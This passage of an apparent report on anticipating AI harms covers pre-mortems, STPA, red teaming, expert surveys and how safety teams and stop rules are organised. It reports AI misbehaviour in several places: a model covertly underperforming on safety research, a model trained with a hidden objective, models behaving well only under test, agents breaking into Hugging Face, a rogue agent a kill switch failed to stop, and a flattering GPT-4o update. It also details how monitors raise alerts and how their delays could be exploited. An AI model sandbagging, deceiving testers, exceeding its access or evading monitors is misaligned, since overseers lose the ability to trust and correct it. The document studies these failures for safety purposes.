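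Imagining failure can also lead people to blame causes outside their control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Pre-mortems reduced overconfidence, but participants more often blamed their imagined failures on things like luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These participants worked alone on personal tasks, but a company could make the same mistake by filling its list of reasons with hackers, careless parents and hostile journalists. The leader could counter this by asking what the company had done to allow each reason on the list.

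EFCOG's field data come from 39 pre-mortems at Savannah River, which identified 1,232 risks, or about 32 each, in an average of three hours. On the projects with a finished risk register, 313 of the 425 registered risks (74%) came from the pre-mortem. A later review of each part of the project found the rest, and about the same proportion of those were serious. These figures overstate the pre-mortem's advantage, because it came first and so was credited with every obvious risk. They also leave out the risks that both exercises missed, which nobody could count.

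A team also has to decide whether to keep a record of its pre-mortems. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used pre-mortems in government, feared that the results would leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for a strategy, so they ran them quietly in a trusted group and wrote nothing down. A company that fears lawsuits may be tempted to do the same, but then its staff could not check a year later which worries had been justified.

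### System-theoretic process analysis

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by asking how each part of a system could break. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which nothing broke. On a ferry in Washington State, for example, rental cars would not start on arrival because the ferry's movement had triggered an anti-theft device designed to disable any car that moved with its engine off.

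System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding such problems, and it treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts work in four steps:

1. They name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up.
3. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe.
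4. They work out why someone or something might give an unsafe command, or why a safe one might not take effect.

The Mars Polar Lander is a standard example of a computer with a wrong process model, the term analysts use for the computer's picture of the situation. Thomas (2024) explains that the computer switched off the thrusters while the craft was still in the air, 40 metres above the surface according to the handbook. Vibration from the legs unfolding had produced a false touchdown signal.

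The company with the chatbot for teenagers might decide to prevent deaths, injuries, lost friendships, lost sleep and breaches of privacy. In the diagram, the company controls the chatbot through training and instructions, the chatbot influences the teenager through its messages, and parents can limit phone use. The chatbot learns about the teenager only from what the teenager types. The company sees ratings and hours of use, and the parents see almost nothing.

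Thomas (2013) lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. They can be applied to the helpline number:

| The command is unsafe if the chatbot | Example |
|---|---|
| does not give it when needed | A teenager hints at self-harm in slang, and the chatbot carries on chatting |
| gives it when it does harm | The number appears while an abusive parent is looking at the screen |
| gives it too early or too late | The number appears after two hours, when the teenager has stopped reading |
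| stops too soon or goes on too long | The chatbot shows the number once and returns to cheerful role play, or shows it so often that teenagers learn which words to avoid |

Applying the fourth step to the company itself gives the most interesting result. Suppose managers treat long conversations and high ratings as signs that users are happy, and train the chatbot to produce more of both. A teenager who has dropped their friends and talks to the chatbot until three in the morning also produces long conversations and high ratings. Like the lander's computer, the company would have a false picture, in this case of its users, and would make the chatbot more engaging as the harm grew. The diagram also shows that parents can act but have no information, while the company has information that it misreads.

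*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The steps worked, with some changes. The researchers had to consider losses beyond death and damage, such as lost privacy or creativity. They also found that an AI system's role can change. For example, an alarm meant to advise doctors in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. Finally, they added a kind of hazard that analysts of fixed machinery rarely consider, in which retraining or a new use gives a system abilities that its safeguards did not allow for.

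These case studies show that STPA is usable for AI, but not that it finds more real hazards than other methods. The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked them against the literature and with experts, but had no comparison group. STPA also takes time, as the insulin case required monthly meetings with researchers for eight months.

A developer of general-purpose models would also face possible uses too varied to fit in one diagram. For the image generators, Rismani and colleagues had to narrow part of the analysis to producing and publishing one output. Analysts also start from losses they have already thought of, so if the chatbot team had not listed lost friendships, it would have had no reason to ask which commands might cause them.

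### Red teaming without a list of targets

A red team often receives a list of harmful outputs and tries to get the model to produce them. To find unknown faults, a company can instead give testers plenty of time with the system and ask them to look for anything worrying. Testers of the companion chatbot might pose as 14-year-olds for three weeks and discover that it says it will be lonely whenever a user tries to leave, or that it gives harmless-looking diet tips which together amount to a plan for starving. The designers would probably not learn this from a meeting or a diagram, because nobody designed the chatbot to do it.

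Experience with conventional software can help testers who have no list of harms decide where to look. Epstein reports that Herb Hecht, a colleague on a NASA project, found that well-tested software fails more often in its rarely used parts and that these failures are more severe. All the programs that failed under three rare conditions also failed under two, though perhaps less badly, and three-quarters of those that failed under two also failed under one. Testers should therefore try unusual conditions and follow up small failures. This is only an analogy for neural networks, which have no separate lines of rarely used code, but their developers do test common uses most.

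In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on this kind of open-ended search. Its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. The fourth could only talk to the model, without access to its internal workings or training data. The result is more encouraging for companies than for outside testers, who often lack that access. But the researchers had planted a fault, whereas a real red team cannot know whether one exists or when to stop looking.

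Red teaming is also poorly suited to harms that build up slowly or across many people. For example, adults who pose as 14-year-olds for three weeks cannot find out whether real teenagers would gradually lose friends.

### Writing scenarios with the people affected

Teenagers, parents and school counsellors know things about the chatbot's likely effects that its developers don't. In a scenario workshop, the company could ask them to write short stories set a year after launch. One teenager might write about friends comparing what their chatbots had said about each other. Another might write about a girl who tells the chatbot that she is being bullied, feels better, and so never tells a teacher. A counsellor would see the danger, because schools can stop bullying only if someone reports it.

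Katzman and colleagues recommend this kind of participation, using an imagined chatbot for veterans as an example. They suggest that including transgender veterans and social scientists would reveal that the chatbot might exclude some people or respond badly to sensitive subjects. Planning a response in advance would also raise the question of whether staff should call the police when a user is in crisis or provide support as veterans themselves have defined it.

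There is little evidence that participation improves foresight, though two cases from Rismani and colleagues suggest it might. For the image generators, they interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15, and their list of losses included creativity, diversity and accessibility. For the sepsis system, they relied mainly on one meeting and a published article, and privacy was the only loss they listed that was unrelated to health or performance. However, art and medicine involve different values, so participation may not explain the difference.

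A workshop can leave out the people most at risk. A teenager who spends every evening alone with a chatbot is less likely to volunteer than one with a busy social life. Participants also know more about their own lives than about what the next model will be able to do.

### Surveys of experts

In the Delphi method, experts who never have to meet give anonymous ratings with their reasons. They then read one another's reasons and can revise their ratings in the next round. Because they do not know who said what, they are less likely to defer to a famous colleague.

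For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

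This survey ranks risks that people have already named. Its 24 categories came from a review of 74 earlier frameworks, which together listed 1,725 risks. Experts had difficulty rating one category, harm to AI systems themselves, because the severity scale covered only harm to people, institutions and the like. A company planning a chatbot for teenagers could learn from such a survey that experts take overreliance on AI seriously, but not that teenagers who confide in chatbots might stop confiding in teachers.

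The probabilities need careful handling. If organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, and the others more than 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

1 − (0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶) ≈ 89%

The risks overlap heavily, so the implied overall probability is lower, though it can't be below the 21.5% that the experts gave to dangerous capabilities alone. "Catastrophe" also covers events as different as more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. A company can reasonably use the ranking to question its priorities, but it should not use the percentages to calculate risk.

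### Tools that prompt developers with possible harms

Developers who have no time for workshops can use software or charts that suggest harms. Farsight, which researchers at Google developed, works while a developer writes instructions for a language model. It displays news reports about related AI incidents and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. In a study, 42 people who build AI prototypes were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. Katzman and colleagues note that Farsight's users also wanted suggestions for preventing the harms.

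AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI) pairs each common type of AI error with each group of people the system might affect, and turns each pair into a short story with a gap. Crowd workers and a language model then fill in the harm. For the companion chatbot, one pair might be "wrongly concludes that the user is in danger" and "younger brother who shares the tablet", someone few people would think of unprompted. In tests on five AI applications, the tool produced 4,113 descriptions of possible harms, and crowd workers and the model together gave more varied answers than either did alone.

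*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares how well a system would have to perform with how well it realistically could. Speech recognition that makes some mistakes is good enough for voicemail but not for a court record. The researchers studied 774 cases of AI use, 261 of them harmful, and drew up seven charts on which a team can place its idea before building anything. A mediocre model is good enough for a companion chatbot's small talk, but recognising a suicidal teenager from a few ambiguous words requires expert judgement and almost no errors. A company using the charts would therefore see that it should not rely on the chatbot to spot danger.

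The charts would be less likely to help people foresee dependence. A teenager may come to depend on the chatbot because it is good company, so the harm would come from the system working well. Saxena and colleagues also left out deliberate misuse, such as an adult using the app to approach children. They have made only a preliminary check of the charts, on six case studies.

### More ideas or better ideas?

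A useful method must add real dangers to the list without adding too many imaginary ones. Suppose a brainstorming team lists 20 harms, four of them real dangers, and a pre-mortem team lists 26, of which only the same four are real. The second list is 30% longer, but it contains no additional real dangers and leaves the company with six more false leads to investigate.

Most experiments on these methods measure how many ideas people produce, how confident they are or what they think of the exercise. Gallop's torpedo study is a valuable exception because it compared the teams' answers with a real event. AI companies could copy it by giving teams the launch plan of an older product and checking whether they identify the harm that followed. They would have to choose cases the teams had never heard of, or the teams would remember the answer.

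Even this would measure only the harms that teams found or missed in past cases. False leads are harder to count, because a predicted harm that never occurred might have been impossible, possible but avoided by chance, or prevented.

A company can also estimate how many harms it is still missing by having two teams work separately, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the first team lists n₁ plausible harms, the second lists n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

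N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one team lists 30 harms, another lists 24, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 (30 × 24 ÷ 12). The teams have found 42 different harms, so about 18 remain. The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every harm is equally easy to find. Two teams of engineers with similar training will think of many of the same harms, and the large overlap will make their search look more complete than it is, so the second team should have a different background. Even then, the estimate does not cover harms that neither team could have imagined.

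Epstein would object that this puts too much weight on results. He argues that people learn most from building a risk analysis, questioning its assumptions and trying to assign values, and that the final numbers matter much less. Klein similarly believes that a pre-mortem makes a team more alert to early signs of trouble. A team that has imagined midnight messages keeping children awake may well react sooner to the first complaint about sleep, even if its other predictions were wrong. This is plausible, but neither offers data on whether such teams notice problems sooner.

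### Using AI models to imagine harms

AI models can already do much of the work of generating ideas. A model can write a thousand pre-mortem answers, suggest unsafe versions of every command in an STPA diagram, or play teenagers with different problems in long conversations with the chatbot. It can also draw on psychology, law and education, even if the company has no specialists in those fields. This could let a small company do a brief search for harms when it would otherwise do none.

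Reviewing the 4,113 harms from the AHA! tests at five minutes each would take one person about 343 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Professionals who tried AHA! said the tool could replace the difficulty of thinking of harms with the difficulty of reviewing them. A company could have a second model sort the list, but it would then have to trust that model's judgement of which harms matter.

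Models used as judges can favour their own output, so a second copy of the same model might rate the first one's list too highly. The list may also contain few new ideas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in November 2026 that models reuse existing ideas. This matters less for foreseeing harm than for original research, because a model could still give engineers knowledge they lack, such as what counsellors know about bullying, but it is a bigger problem for harms that nobody has described. It also affects the estimate from two overlapping lists, because two runs of the same model may produce nearly identical lists and wrongly suggest that almost nothing is missing.

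A model asked to imagine harms might also covertly do worse work than it can. OpenAI found in November 2026 that one of its models did this on safety research. Safety research covers many kinds of work, so the result may not carry over to imagining harms. But a model might do well at listing ways a chatbot could hurt a teenager and still do poorly when asked to play an adult who is trying to exploit one. If so, it would do its worst work on the red teaming that is most needed. The company would probably not notice, since a list with harms missing can look complete.

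Companies can check whether a model ignores familiar faults in much the same way as Anthropic tested its four teams. They can plant known faults in a practice system and count how many the model reports, or give it the same task under different descriptions and compare the results. But a model that recognises that it is being tested might behave well only during the test. It is therefore safer for people to list possible harms themselves before they see the model's list. Their ideas will be more independent, and a school counsellor's short list may include a harm missing from a thousand machine-written answers.

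## How can a company be organised so that foresight changes its decisions?

A list of possible harms protects people only if someone who can change or delay the product acts on it. Whether that happens depends partly on where a company puts the people who look for harms. They have to work closely with the staff who build the models, or they will not understand the system or hear about odd behaviour in time. They also have to be independent enough to oppose a release that those colleagues have spent months preparing, and working closely together makes that harder. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers who understood the booster seals worked for the firm that made them, and nobody thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the telephone call about whether to launch.

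### Separate, embedded and mixed teams

A company can give its safety staff their own department, place them inside research and product teams, or combine the two.

| Arrangement | What the company gains | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate department | Safety staff can object without angering their own manager | They learn of decisions late, and the builders can ignore them |
| Staff embedded in research and product teams | They see early results and can still influence the design | They come to share the team's deadlines and beliefs, and their manager wants to release the product |
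| Mixed, in which staff sit with the builders but a separate head decides their pay and promotion | They see the work up close and have some protection | Two managers give them conflicting orders, and the separate head knows the work mostly from their reports |

A safety team's source of funding matters as much as its reporting line. After NASA lost the shuttle Columbia, the investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Managers who needed a launch would no longer have been able to waive a requirement themselves.

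OpenAI has tried several arrangements. In 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* recounts that the company pledged 20% of its computing power to this work, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In October 2024 the company closed its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, as The Obsolete Newsletter reported. Another team, Mission Alignment, lasted 16 months, until February 2026. Neither Superalignment nor Mission Alignment lasted long enough to complete a two-year study of, for example, how chatbots affect children's learning.

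In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, by aidatumpoint, criticises this reporting line. Chen told staff that integration would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Gizmodo also quoted him as saying that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which had made it harder than ever to coordinate safety work.

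Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Chen's point about speed supports both sides. When release cycles are short, a separate team that checks the finished model will often be too late to change it, but everyone who reports to the person responsible for the next model is also under more pressure.

The merged structure has stopped at least one release, that of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Saachi Jain, who had taken over from Heidecke, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. The cancellation is some evidence against the critics, though OpenAI had a sister model, GPT-6.1 Sol, ready to sell and released it the next day.

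It is also unclear how much the July changes had to do with safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes a wider replacement of executives, including the chief revenue officer, before an expected stock market listing. One of its sources called the departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI had reorganised to cut safety procedures.

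### Who can stop a run

A safety team can only advise if it has no authority to stop work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had no clear rules on who could halt a test. OpenAI has since extended its automated monitors to such tests. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

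At OpenAI, the people who want a run to continue must now prove that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced on the night before the Challenger launch.

The monitors may take up to 30 minutes to raise an alert, so a model could act for an hour before anyone stops it. OpenAI says it ultimately aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases. But a shutdown may fail. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, has cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

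Staff can also weaken the rule without breaking it. Suppose the monitors raise ten severe alerts a week and the responders can clear seven of them within half an hour. They would then pause work three times a week, or about 150 times a year. If nearly all those alerts proved false, researchers waiting for results would complain, and responders would start to clear doubtful alerts more quickly. A company could guard against this by checking a sample of the cleared alerts each month to see how many were real.

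The decision to restart matters as much as the decision to stop, since OpenAI resumed its tests in July before it understood what its agents had been doing. It says its new rules also specify who can approve a restart. After the break-in, OpenAI paused much of its research computing, reviewed the jobs one by one, and gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to better-isolated systems. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had shown how urgent they were.

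The monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, so they would not have raised an alert about the GPT-4o update that flattered users. A company could apply the same principle to vaguer worries by, for example, letting any expert tester hold a release for two days, during which the team that wants to launch must either answer the worry or test it. Two days would probably have been enough to compare the old and new GPT-4o on a few hundred emotional messages. A power to hold releases indefinitely would be stronger in theory, but managers would soon stop giving it to anyone likely to use it.

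### Written answers and reports without blame

Staff who raise a concern often get a spoken reply or none at all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its employees file a formal "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews and a senior official answers in writing. An AI company could use a similar process before each release. The most useful answers would state what evidence would change the decision, so that the company reconsiders if that evidence appears.

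Someone other than the person who set such a condition should have to agree before it is lifted. At NASA, Lawrence Mulloy could waive the constraint he had placed on shuttle launches, and he did so six times. Written answers can also become boilerplate, and a company that fears lawsuits may discourage them.

People must also be willing to report their own mistakes. Karl Weick, a psychologist who studied how organisations handle surprises, gives an example in *Sense and Reliability*, an interview with Coutu. After a Redstone missile went out of control in testing, an engineer admitted that he might have short-circuited it, and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun sent him a bottle of champagne. The engineer turned out to be right, and his report made an expensive redesign unnecessary.

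American pilots can report their own errors to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA itself cannot punish pilots, and an AI company could similarly have an outside body collect reports from its staff.

A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it. Nobody at Anthropic saw Claude send a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company found out weeks later from its records. AI companies therefore need both a safe way to report near misses and people who search the logs for them.

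A no-blame scheme also has to exclude some conduct, and staff need to know in advance what it excludes. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information, shows how unclear this can be. Joshua Achiam, the company's former chief futurist, agreed that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought the company had said too little about the kind of information involved for anyone to judge whether such a damaging step was justified.

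### Newcomers, outsiders and the board

Weick observes that newcomers notice oddities that long-serving staff miss, but tend to keep quiet for fear of looking stupid. A company could rotate staff between safety and research every year or so and ask each arrival to write down whatever seems strange in the first month. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one power plant, partly to keep inspectors objective. But rotation interrupts the slow growth of expertise needed to recognise unfamiliar harms. It also gives a researcher who expects to rejoin the product team next year a reason to avoid antagonising it.

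Outside researchers do not depend on the company for promotion, but they still need it to give them access. METR could investigate the break-in at Hugging Face only after the damage, and within limits that OpenAI had agreed to. Outsiders would be more useful for foresight if they had continuous access to test records and could choose what to look at. A company would have to protect its secrets and its users' privacy, as it already does with contractors.

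A board can overrule the chief executive, which nobody on the staff can do. OpenAI has given its Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors, the power to delay a release, and OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee would oversee the review of the Hugging Face incident. However, directors know mainly what managers tell them, so a board can suffer from the same structural secrecy as NASA's senior reviewers. Directors would learn more if they had a few technical staff of their own who could read logs and talk to engineers without a manager present.

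Directors who use their power may also lose it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 for not being candid with it, and the company rehired him within days. Fortune (2024) reported that three directors who focused on the safety of highly capable AI then lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said this confirmed his doubts about the company.

### How information travels

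Formal powers are of little use if the relevant facts never reach the people who hold them. Ron Westrum, the sociologist who wrote about requisite imagination with Anthony Adamski, distinguished three types of organisation by how they handle information:

- **Pathological:** Leaders care most about their own power. People hoard information, bosses punish whoever brings bad news, and after a failure they look for a scapegoat.
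- **Bureaucratic:** People care most about rules and their department's territory. They tolerate the bearer of bad news but do not listen, and they treat new ideas as a nuisance.
- **Generative:** People care most about the shared goal. Managers train staff to bring bad news, and a failure leads to an inquiry.

OpenAI's handling of its agents' message board looks like a bureaucratic failure. Apparently nobody punished the staff who noticed the board, but the leaders who needed to know did not learn how significant it was. Outsiders can't tell whether the later dismissals are a sign of something worse.

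These labels are much easier to apply after an accident than before one. A single company can also be generative in its research group and bureaucratic in its legal department. The best evidence that the idea suits fast-moving firms comes from the DevOps Research and Assessment programme's surveys, in which software teams that describe their culture as generative also report faster and more reliable software delivery. But the same people rated both the culture and the results, and reliable software can still harm its users.

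### Habits of organisations that rarely fail

Weick and his colleague Kathleen Sutcliffe identified five habits that high-reliability organisations share:

- **Preoccupation with failure.** Control-room operators at a nuclear plant take note when an automatic system responds oddly, even though they have probably never seen a serious accident.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** Before shutting down an air supply, workers check the pipes for valves that someone has added since the drawings were finished.
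- **Sensitivity to operations.** Managers pay attention to front-line work. The most successful commanders at wildfires are the ones who listen best to their crews.
- **Commitment to resilience.** Staff try to catch failures while they are small, and practise recovering from them.
- **Deference to expertise.** The person who knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

Another of Weick's stories suggests why these habits need support from the rest of the organisation. Until the 1960s, paediatricians and radiologists in Boulder, Colorado, would not consider that parents might be injuring their own children, because they would not have known what to do next. They began to recognise abuse after social workers who knew how to arrange protection joined their teams. An AI company may find it easier to see that users are becoming dependent on a chatbot once it employs someone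 who knows how to respond. Staff would also be less tempted to avoid finding hazards, because they would no longer have to deal with them alone.

The five habits may transfer only partly to AI developers. An aircraft carrier's crew lands similar planes thousands of times and so learns what normal looks like, whereas a frontier developer replaces its model within months. A developer that slows down may also lose customers to competitors, a risk that a navy does not face. Weick warns that constant mergers, divisions and changes of boss leave people unsure whom they work for and why, which describes OpenAI's safety staff in recent years better than it describes the staff of a control room.

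The research has weaknesses even for stable organisations. Researchers chose organisations with good records and then looked for what they had in common, but organisations with poor records may have some of the same habits, and safe organisations may drift as NASA did. The political scientist Scott Sagan also found that a good record can hide narrow escapes. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a night in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear he had mistaken for an intruder and set off a sabotage alarm. A wrongly wired alarm at a Wisconsin airfield then sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters with orders to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway. Each alarm or automatic shutdown that a company adds can also go wrong.

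### Learning from failed rockets

Rocket makers resemble AI developers in some ways, since they build few vehicles, change the designs and compete for prestige and money. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied the global satellite launch industry and found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. How much an organisation learned depended on its earlier experience and on the size of the failure.

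This supports treating a near miss as a failure, which people often do not do. But when a rocket explodes, its owner knows that something went wrong and which launch to investigate, whereas OpenAI's faulty update to GPT-4o at first looked like a success.

A company also loses knowledge gained from failure when the people who have it leave. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, OpenAI lost Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of its AI safety teams, in July 2026. Andrea Vallone, who led its safety research on mental health, left about a year after Brundage. A company can keep written reports, but new staff will not remember which details seemed unimportant at the time.

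### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of "responsible AI" work, a term that covers fairness, privacy, safety and related aims. The studies were published between 2019 and August 2025 and used interviews, surveys or observation to learn how people in industry do this work.

The reviewers found that more practitioners know about these issues and take them seriously, that the work has become a routine part of many jobs, and that companies increasingly use toolkits, guidelines and standard documentation. But many practitioners still lack the expertise, training and organisational support to do the work well, and the tools often do not fit the product or the way a team builds it. Companies have also begun to consult users and specialists from other fields, though practitioners often struggle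 to involve them meaningfully.

A company could therefore adopt every available tool and still have nobody with the time or authority to act on the results. The reviewers want researchers to stop listing known problems and instead design and test whole arrangements inside companies. They recommend long-term studies, since a tool that looks useful in a workshop may be forgotten a year later.

Only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. Interviews are good at revealing obstacles, because an engineer can explain why nobody read her report. They cannot show whether companies with embedded safety staff cause less harm than companies with separate departments. Most of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia, so they also provide little evidence about Chinese developers.

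Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus, list clear internal processes for escalating concerns among the things research should improve. They add that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods but lacked incentives to use them. If so, companies can adopt a sensible stop rule without waiting for better experiments, but they will also need an incentive to use it.

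### What departing staff said in 2026

Some of the most detailed accounts of how these companies work come from former employees. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he did not explain exactly why he was leaving.

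Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported his concern about unsafe practices and about people underestimating the technology. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, good information flow would help OpenAI more than Anthropic, where staff already know the danger and continue to race.

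Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity. He agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best and that its current models posed little risk, but he conceded that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Robinson made a more practical criticism in The Atlantic on 3 October. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft fly safely or preventing nuclear meltdowns. He wanted AI companies to hire such people and to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning.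 He also wanted new science to show that more capable models would behave well when nobody was watching.

OpenAI releases a system, learns what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports the employee's view that this rush from launch to launch led the company to take too little care. He blamed the company's culture more than its rules, particularly the optimism of people who had always succeeded through confidence and expected to solve problems as they came up.

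OpenAI answered that it does not let models become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. These statements do not address Robinson's point about experts from other industries, which OpenAI could settle by publishing how many such experts it employs.

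Others argued over iterative deployment itself. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called it a massive success because the company had discovered the present dangers that way. Brundage, who had helped spread the term, agreed that some things can be learned only from experience, but he objected to releasing products with known flaws, which speeds up sales without teaching much. Achiam said that Robinson's core criticism was correct and that safety practices good enough for the models of 2025 were no longer enough.

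Mowshowitz thought the problem extended beyond OpenAI. He credited Anthropic with working hard at its safety culture, but reported meeting people there who expected to muddle through because they thought they were better at running things than their rivals. His evidence comes from private conversations, but the attitude he describes is close to the opposite of a preoccupation with failure.

People who resign and speak out are not a random sample of staff. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 safety employees think its culture is dangerous. Over a year, ten of them resign, along with four of the other 80. Critics would make up 71% of the leavers but only 12% of those who remain. A journalist who interviewed the leavers would overestimate the discontent, and a manager who surveyed the remaining staff would underestimate it. The company would also have lost half the people most likely to object to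 its next release.

Money also affects who speaks. Some online commenters quoted by the Chinese news site ifeng argued that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. The same argument applies to those who stay, because their shares may lose value if the public comes to distrust the company. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. Public warnings have become more common since then, perhaps partly because staff are freer to give them.

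There are reasons to take Robinson's account seriously whatever his motives. He helped write the rules he found insufficient, and several of his claims are specific enough that OpenAI could refute them if they were false. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own. He wrote that he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but that the pace inside the company made this nearly impossible. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside.

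## What could make foresight pay under competition?

Legislators, courts, insurers, or agreements among the developers could provide the stronger outside incentives that Robinson wanted. These incentives would have to leave a company better off for having looked for a harm that nobody had named, which is harder than rewarding a good test score or a published policy.

### What European law requires

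The European Union's AI Act requires the companies behind the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks from the models' advanced capabilities that could spread widely through society. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The threat of a fine may lead a company to look for harms even if concern for others would not.

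Companies can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote in 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary but gives a company more legal certainty than proving compliance in another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

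Under that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They have to consider what they learn from monitoring after release, and from serious incidents and near misses involving their own or similar models. They then decide which of the listed risks are systemic and write scenarios of how each might happen. They must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. Suggested sources of information include interviews with experts and members of the public.

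These duties go well beyond OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tracks a risk only if OpenAI can measure it. Under the Code, a signatory that identifies a further systemic risk but cannot define measurable levels for it must find another way to decide how much of that risk is acceptable. The Code's examples of possible risks include harm to public mental health, so a signatory could identify emotional dependence on chatbots as a systemic risk.

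However, the company decides which risks count as systemic. One condition is that the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could therefore leave out the risk that people become dependent on chatbots by arguing that weaker models cause it too. The framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to satisfy new laws covers only four kinds of risk. OpenAI may have considered others in its reports to the Commission's AI Office, but the public sees at most summaries of these reports.

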